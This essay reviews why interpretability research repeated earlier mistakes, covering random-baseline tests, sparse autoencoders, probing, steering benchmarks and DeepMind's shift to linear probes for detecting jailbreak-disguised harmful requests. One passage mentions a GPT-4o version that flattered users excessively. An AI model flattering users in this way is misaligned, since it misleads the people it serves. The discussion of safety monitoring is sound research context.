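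In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied how much interpretability research influences the rest of NLP. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, consisting of all papers from two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus their references and the papers that cite them. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Interpretability also ranked second among the conference tracks in a measure of how often a paper lies on the shortest citation path between two others. The counts are approximate because a classifier guessed the subfield of most papers. On two sets of papers whose subfields were known, it was right about interpretability papers 78% and 88% of the time.

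They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of those outsiders, 60% said that interpretability research had given them ideas. So people in neighbouring parts of NLP were finding this work, and a newcomer to MI could have found it by reading NLP conference papers. This suggests that the failures recurred more because the two communities were separate than because the papers were hard to find.

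The study's category covers any research on how language systems behave or work internally, so the study cannot separate MI papers from probing papers. Mosbach and colleagues also found that the most influential papers outside the subfield cited interpretability findings without being driven by them, so citation counts probably overstate how much those papers relied on the findings.

### The community that gave up saliency maps

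Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the recurrence mainly to the separation of the communities. They describe three debates that MI has repeated: whether correlations are enough or causal evidence is needed, whether to look for simple features or complex subnetworks, and how flexible the mapping between a network and its interpretation may be. Sutter and colleagues reopened the third debate when they aligned random networks with an algorithm.

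The origin of the term "mechanistic interpretability" complicates this account. Chris Olah coined it to distinguish circuit research from saliency maps when distrust of those maps was growing. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect that distrust with seven critical papers from 2016 to 2020, including the weight-randomization study. Whether or not Olah had read those papers, he knew that saliency maps were distrusted and concluded that the field needed a different method.

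Researchers could also have concluded from the same criticism that an explanation from any method needs a comparison with a random network. But they could give up saliency maps without keeping the tests that discredited them. To a researcher who blames the method, the tests seem unnecessary once the method is gone.

Olah and colleagues took their standard of evidence from neuroscience. Three of their seven arguments for curve detectors were classic methods from visual neuroscience, and they thought the seven together met that field's evidentiary standards. They thank neuroscientists for "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses in our work", and credit Brian Wandell with pressing them about tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus changes. Neuroscience was a sensible source, but it had no direct equivalent of the weight-randomization test, because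 a neuroscientist cannot replace an animal's learned connections with random ones. The closest equivalent was the dead salmon study, which showed the need for statistical correction.

The separation explanation also implies that people from outside MI, or with ties to both groups, should have supplied the missing tests, and several did. The researchers who tested OpenAI's neuron descriptions came from NLP. Been Kim co-wrote the study showing that feature visualizations can be fooled, and Tiago Pimentel, who had taken part in the debate over probes, co-wrote the paper on non-linear maps. But MI researchers found the weakness in distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that came from NLP.

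If isolation had slowed mechanistic interpretability down, its tools should have gone untested for longer than the older explainable AI tools did, but the dates do not show this.

| Tool | In use from | First test to expose a problem | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided BackProp | 2015 | 2018, weight randomization | 3 years |
| Attention weights as explanations | 2015 | 2019, altered weights | 4 years |
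| Probes of language networks | 2016 | 2018, untrained networks | 2 years |
| Feature visualization, 2017 version | 2017 | 2020, human study | 3 years |
| GPT-4's neuron descriptions | 2023 | 2023, precision and recall | Under a year |
| DAS | 2023 | 2023, dormant directions | Under a year |
| SAEs on language models | 2023 | 2023 in an appendix, 2025 as a main finding | 0 to 2 years |

The years are approximate, and the list includes only tools from the earlier cases. Far more people worked on interpretability in 2023 than in 2015, which alone could shorten the gaps. Still, after 2023 MI researchers and their critics found problems at least as fast as XAI researchers had found theirs. The separation between the MI and XAI communities may explain more about 2020 to 2022, before MI researchers began publishing at academic conferences.

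The speed of a test is a poor predictor of whether people act on it. In 2026 researchers still usually named neurons from their top inputs, thirteen years after Szegedy and colleagues warned about the practice. But MI researchers did change how they use attention maps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they still present attention patterns as a kind of saliency map, but more often support them with causal evidence.

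### Which failures needed a new test

In five of the eight failures so far, no older test would have exposed the problem without modification. These were the misleading feature visualizations, the BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset, the subspace patches that used dormant directions, the SAE scores that held up with a partly random dictionary, and the many valid circuits in one small network. A suitable test already existed for the other three, which were the SAE scores on random transformers, GPT-4's neuron descriptions, and the overly flexible maps between a network and an algorithm.

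Differences between the tools explain much of why the failures recurred. Most of the older tests were for tools that only read information from a network. A subspace patch also changes the network's activations, an SAE has tens of thousands of latents to choose from, and a circuit comes with a claim about how the network computes its answer.

Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly compared their result to a problem machine learning researchers had long known, that a model trained on one dataset may do badly on another. In the BERT study, the model stayed the same, but its interpretation failed to carry over from one dataset to another. Someone who knew the older problem might have suspected the new one, but would still have had to run several datasets to find it.

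How much the change in methods explains the recurrence depends on whether the lesson of 2018 was a specific procedure or a general principle. Randomizing a classifier's weights layer by layer was of little use to a researcher testing a subspace patch, but the principle of checking how a random version would score applied to nearly every tool. In at least six of the eight cases, the evidence against the tool included a comparison with random directions, neurons, weights or dictionaries. Researchers had to work to design these comparisons, but the idea behind them was old.

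The newness of the tools therefore explains why researchers had to invent each test, but not why a tool could become popular before anyone had tried to invent one. Anthropic's 2023 study shows that a tool could be tested in the same paper that popularized it. The study made SAEs widely known, and for it the team also trained an SAE on a transformer with shuffled weights.

### XAI neglected its own warnings

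Recent evidence suggests that many XAI researchers did no better than mechanistic interpretability researchers, even though the warnings came from their own field. Ignorance of the warnings or separation between the fields is therefore probably not the main cause.

For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. New methods were the main contribution of 77% of the papers. Only 11% formally defined explainability, 11% included a study with human users, and 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful.

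The team checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Errors matter most for rare properties. If the model wrongly answered yes for one paper in nine, it would have reported that 11% of papers had a formal definition even if none did. The sample also mixes the two literatures. About 19% of the papers were mainly about MI, and 31% were about concept-based explanations, a category that includes SAEs and overlaps with MI. The figures therefore describe shared habits and cannot show that either group was worse.

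The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining trained models. This sample is closer to XAI alone, since 24 had used feature attribution and only 4 had used MI. Eight of the 34 (23.5%) had either not checked whether their explanations were correct or assumed they were. Five of those eight trusted the explanations because they matched their expectations.

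Fifteen respondents (44.1%) checked the explanations against expert knowledge, which shows whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful. A 2023 review by Nauta and others, which Moshkovitz and colleagues quote, found that a third of the XAI papers it examined relied only on anecdotal evidence.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, counted human studies in a much larger collection of 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 of these also contained terms that suggested human involvement, and 128 of those (0.7% of the collection) included some form of human study.

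The gap between 0.7% and 11% comes at least partly from how the two teams chose their papers. A keyword search picks up many papers that mention interpretability only in passing, and it can miss human studies that use other terms. Moshkovitz and colleagues kept only papers that were primarily about explainability. Both figures are low for a field that often says its aim is to help people understand models. But human studies mostly test whether an explanation is useful to someone. They would not have revealed that a saliency map ignores the network's weights, and a persuasive map might even have done well in one. The counts show that researchers neglected calls for human evaluation, which go back at least to 2017, but the survey is better evidence that they neglected tests of faithfulness.

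#### Whether awareness was the problem

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the core issue "is not awareness, but misalignment" between what explanations are for, how researchers validate and evaluate them, and how people use them. They note that earlier papers called for better practice with little effect. In their view, results don't accumulate because researchers develop a method first and only later decide what it is for and how to test it.

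Their survey does not establish the claim about awareness, because it did not ask respondents whether they knew of the earlier criticism. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The team takes this as a sign that the field has no agreed evaluation framework, but some of the fifteen may never have come across the existing tests. The gaps within XAI that Cunningham and Greene mapped make that more likely.

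The diagnosis also needs some care when applied to MI. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that claim to help users, and say they are not targeting research on model internals whose main goal is to understand deep learning scientifically. Much MI research has that goal. Even so, people who used attribution methods often ran none of the tests their field had published for them. Longer reference lists in MI papers would probably not have been enough to prevent the same omission.

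### Incentives as a fourth explanation

Incentives could explain why both literatures behaved alike. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the 34 respondents why they had chosen a method, 18 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. Respondents could give several reasons, and those who had good experiences may have been more willing to take part. But a method can clearly spread for reasons unrelated to whether it passes a test.

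Researchers also have reasons to produce new methods. Suraj Srinivas, one of the position paper's lead authors, describes a workshop he organized with several colleagues in 2023 in a personal account, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026). They wanted to attract papers on practical applications of XAI, because leading conferences were publishing many new methods but few demonstrations of their use. Few people submitted papers on applications, even though the workshop asked for them. Srinivas thinks some of these problems are typical of a young field. The position paper asks reviewers to treat a well-posed problem or a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in itself, which implies that they often do not.

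MI has similar pressures. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the whole community. They list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone to its 2023 results on SAEs, and note that NLP researchers had been interested in sparse representations since at least 2018. Heap and colleagues published their comparison with random transformers in 2025, after those follow-ups. Bricken and colleagues put their own evidence against the auto-interpretability score in an appendix, and few people who adopted the tool had much reason to examine it.

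Guided BackProp, attention maps and SAEs all became popular before other researchers published papers focused on their weaknesses. We would expect this order if inventors get more credit for a new tool than for a test that might discredit it. Critics can publish a paper focused on such a test only once enough people use the tool to care about the result.

One objection is that methods often come before theory in machine learning, so explainability's foundations may emerge later, as they have begun to in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because a better network made fewer mistakes on a benchmark. Explainability has no comparable signal, and an explanation that reflects nothing in the model can look as good as a correct one. Without a score that falls when an explanation is wrong, popularity and ease of use count for more.

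Incentives are a plausible explanation but hard to test. Tools come before critiques in most sciences, and nobody has measured whether interpretability researchers are rewarded less for a critique than for a new method. Some critics in MI have been rewarded. Heap and colleagues presented their paper at a leading conference, and Neel Nanda, one of the best-known MI researchers, co-wrote the critique of subspace patching.

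### Which explanation fits which case

Changes in method best explain the five failures that needed a new test. An MI researcher who had read every paper on saliency maps, probes and attention would still have had to discover that a direction's information and its effect can come from different places. In these cases, the missing citations mainly deprived earlier researchers of credit.

Incentives explain the three late adoptions better than ignorance does. The tests were available and the tools were popular. The same was true of Guided BackProp in XAI, where no gap between communities could explain the failure. Unread papers probably explain only the parts of a diagnosis that researchers worked out again, such as Heap and colleagues' account of why random transformers score well.

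The separation between the two communities probably made all of this worse, especially before 2023, but its effect is hard to isolate because the people who kept to MI forums also worked with the newest tools and were most drawn to them. One way to tell these causes apart would be to ask the researchers who introduced each tool which older tests they knew at the time, and why they did or did not run them.

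## What the repetition cost

Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some saliency maps barely change when a network's weights are randomized. The equivalent study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on large language models appeared more than six years later, in January 2025. Researchers only began training SAEs on language models in 2023, so nobody could have tested them before then. The table therefore splits each delay into the years before and after the mechanistic interpretability (MI) tool came into use. The table's figures are differences between calendar years.

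| Older test | Nearest equivalent in MI | Total delay | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions in image classifiers (2013) | Partly random SAE dictionaries (2026) | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Random weights for saliency maps (2018) | Random transformers for SAEs (2025) | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Random labels for probes (2019) | The same control for causal abstraction (2024) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
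| Several datasets for one neuron (2021) | Precision and recall of GPT-4's descriptions (2023) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 27 total years, 21 passed before the tool existed. Researchers could have avoided at most the other six, and three of those were for a test that needed a new design. For SAEs on language models, the avoidable delay was nearly 16 months, from Anthropic's study in October 2023 to January 2025.

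### What researchers built in those 16 months

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares eight SAE designs. Anthropic's came first, and the other seven appeared between April and December 2024. Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by indirect measures such as how well they reconstruct activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the latents of all eight designs, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

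A random baseline would not have provided that warning, because trained SAEs reconstruct activations clearly better than partly random ones. An SAE could easily beat a random dictionary and still do worse than an ordinary probe. That would be a failed application, in which a tool does a job worse than something simpler. It is a different finding from a failed baseline, in which a tool and a random version of it score much the same, so the score is poor evidence that the tool works.

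### Probing

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help on a practical task, and chose probing because they thought SAEs might have an advantage there. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, especially when data are scarce or unreliable. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve this person's results.

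With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance on new data fell slightly. SAE probes also did not meaningfully improve performance when the researchers reduced the training data, made one answer rare, or flipped some labels.

Sparse autoencoder probes did worse than logistic regression, a linear probe, when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64. A researcher who had named the latent "mentions of living rooms" would have made the mistake that Bolukbasi and colleagues described in 2021. Testing on a second dataset, as they recommended, would have exposed it.

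Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues at first found something similar. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, that rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern in which the team was "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once it looked hard for a strong baseline.

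Comparing trained SAEs with random dictionaries would have given a partial warning, since random dictionaries do nearly as well when a probe may use only one latent. But that comparison could not have shown how either would do against logistic regression.

### Steering

Researchers also hoped to steer a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations, so that the model writes about the corresponding concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this with other ways of controlling a model. Several of them had also worked on distributed alignment search or on testing GPT-4's neuron descriptions.

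AxBench tested 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, and a language model wrote example texts with each one. AxBench then measured how well each method could detect the concept in new texts and how well it could steer the model towards it. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails completely on one scores zero.

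| Method | Detection (guessing gives 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: fine-tune small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means: subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
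| Linear artificial tomography (LAT): a direction found from differences between pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |

SAEs performed worse than a simple subtraction and much worse than prompting. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, far above the SAE latents chosen by description. The simpler methods are also cheap. The 144 training examples for a concept cost less than a cent to generate, at under $0.00006 each. But someone has to name the concept in advance, whereas an SAE might find one that nobody had thought of.

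In this case an early random baseline might have misled people. On causal editing, a related task, SAEs with completely random directions did much worse than trained ones, which would have encouraged researchers to try steering.

Testing the descriptions would have been more useful. Using labelled examples to choose latents raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many published descriptions had pointed to the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are often skewed towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Anthropic's comparison with a shuffled transformer had shown in 2023 that the auto-interpretability score favours single-token latents. But the latents that were better for detection did not improve steering, so the descriptions could not be the whole problem.

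Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They labelled latents with the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, by matching how often each latent was active in a post to the post's tags. On several of the 11 sites, steering with the best-matched latents did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better, and it also improved with these simpler labels.

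Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. The improvement Jørgensen and Hansen report therefore probably comes from the labels and the choice of latents. They kept only the 50 best matches and filtered out latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, although dropping that filter made only a modest difference. They show that some latents steer well when researchers label them carefully, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept still can't count on finding a latent for it.

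### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was making basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that they had put a lot of work into SAEs without knowing how well SAEs worked. They reasoned that a promising tool should already help with some task that can be described without mentioning interpretability.

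They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The training set had 4,046 examples. The final test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that did not appear in training. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters or list synonyms for its key words.

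A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, though the team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, so the SAE was probably losing information about harmful intent.

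A random baseline tests whether learned weights matter, so it could not have revealed what the tool left out. A comparison with a linear probe was enough to reveal it, and researchers outside the MI community had been training linear probes for years.

This experiment was only one of the team's reasons for changing course. Smith and colleagues also cited known defects of SAEs, a shortage of convincing successes, and negative results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge. Two of these sources share authors, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda also co-wrote the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs, but they did not call SAEs useless, and they said it was hard to tell whether a flaw was fundamental or fixable.

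Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the probing experiments tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, which is a claim about classification more than about SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce probes that work better on new data. He also argued that when a method unrelated to interpretability performs best, that should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large performance gap suggests SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had reason to be disappointed.

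In the same discussion, another researcher described a missed opportunity. During a 2023 mentoring programme, his group had found that subtracting average activations worked very well for both steering and classification, but they published this only as one figure in another paper and did not compare it with SAEs, which were just appearing. AxBench made the comparison about two years later and found that subtraction outperformed SAEs.

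### Credibility

Two months after DeepMind's announcement, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott used it to argue that the field should receive fewer resources. Their AI Frontiers essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), lists feature visualization, saliency maps, the BERT illusion, a laborious circuit study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, and SAEs as one record of failure, and calls the field's returns "roughly nonexistent".

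The list shows how failures with different causes can damage the same reputation, since it makes little difference to a reader outside the field which community made which mistake. It includes saliency maps, although Chris Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" to separate his work from them. The essay also dates the saliency result to 2020, two years late, which makes the warning look more recent than it was.

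Hendrycks and Hiscott also raise an objection to MI that would hold even if every tool had passed every test. They argue that a model whose weights take up terabytes is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that shorter explanations leave out the rare cases where risks often arise. They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and which Hendrycks helped develop. In AxBench, LAT, a representation engineering method, did slightly better at detection than SAE latents chosen by their descriptions and slightly worse at steering. This result suggests that switching methods would not have avoided the disappointment, although representation engineering includes other methods.

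Potts, a co-author of *AxBench*, answered the field's sceptics in August 2025 by pointing to improvements that came from analysing networks. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. He was less confident about safety, where he had no success story. When a version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of circuits or activations played a part.

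The sceptics Potts meets doubt that interpretability is possible, necessary or useful. He discusses six sceptical positions, and none of them is that interpretability researchers keep fooling themselves. This is one researcher's impression, but it suggests that the lack of practical results has hurt the field's credibility more than the repeated illusions have.

Potts also warns against dismissing a field early, and notes that people once considered neural networks and number theory irrelevant. This is weak support for MI because he lists only fields that succeeded.

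### What the separate work produced

Researchers who rework a known problem sometimes find a better test than the original. Heap and colleagues started with the weight-randomization test and arrived at token entropy, which shows how a random transformer's latents differ from a trained one's. Smith and colleagues improved the auto-interpretability score by weighting each latent by how often it is active, which exposes a flaw in the usual method. That method averages the score over randomly drawn latents, so rare and frequent latents count equally, and a dictionary can score well even if its most frequently active latents make no sense.

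MI researchers also corrected themselves quickly. AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues' study, and DeepMind's announcement all appeared within 18 months of Anthropic's first SAE paper, and some of the researchers behind them had built SAEs. Kantamneni's team wrote that they had "really wanted SAEs to win".

SAEs were still useful for finding flaws in datasets. They helped the DeepMind team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets. The team cleaned the data and thought this slightly favoured the linear probes in its comparison, because those probes might otherwise have learned the formatting differences. Kantamneni and colleagues found that in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Logistic regression could have revealed the same flaw, so the advantage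 of SAEs here is mostly convenience.

One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. Three language models voted on whether 1,000 of the dataset's sentences were grammatical, and their vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. The vote may also contain errors, but a trained probe tends to copy mistakes in its labels, which a latent learned without labels cannot do.

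The failed comparisons also led MI researchers back to linear probes, an older tool. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes worked and now expect them to be a way to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

### What reviews promise in 2026

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* said in January 2025 that the field was still well short of most of its scientific and engineering goals, which include monitoring models for dangerous reasoning and predicting their behaviour in new situations. Barez and colleagues (2026) think that understanding a model's internals can complement tests of its behaviour, but are unsure whether current methods can handle the important failures those tests miss. The risks of MI they list include false confidence from a wrong explanation and the diversion of resources from other safety work.

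Newer work on SAEs includes some random comparisons. Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well 100 randomly chosen latents steer a model, and compared the latents their method selected with random ones. Both comparisons use latents from trained SAEs, so neither shows whether random directions would steer equally well. They chose steering partly because a causal test avoids the dataset problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, so they had learned one older lesson. They also call steering "controlled damage" to the model, and consider it more useful for checking what a latent represents than for controlling a product.

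### The cost nobody can calculate

The avoidable delay in testing SAEs on large models was at most the 16 months after Anthropic's first study. That figure doesn't measure wasted effort, which depends on how many researchers would have stopped or changed direction if they had seen a clear random baseline in 2023, and on what they would have done instead.

Some evidence suggests that earlier tests would have led few researchers to stop working on SAEs. Seven new SAE designs followed Anthropic's comparison with a shuffled transformer, though a clearer result might have had more effect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs with random dictionaries and gives the growing number of negative results on practical tasks as its reason. Those results took more resources to produce than the comparison they prompted.

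If researchers had given up on SAEs in 2023, they might have turned to linear probes two years sooner, or to another untested method. They would also have had fewer SAEs to examine and might not have developed some of the sharper tests.
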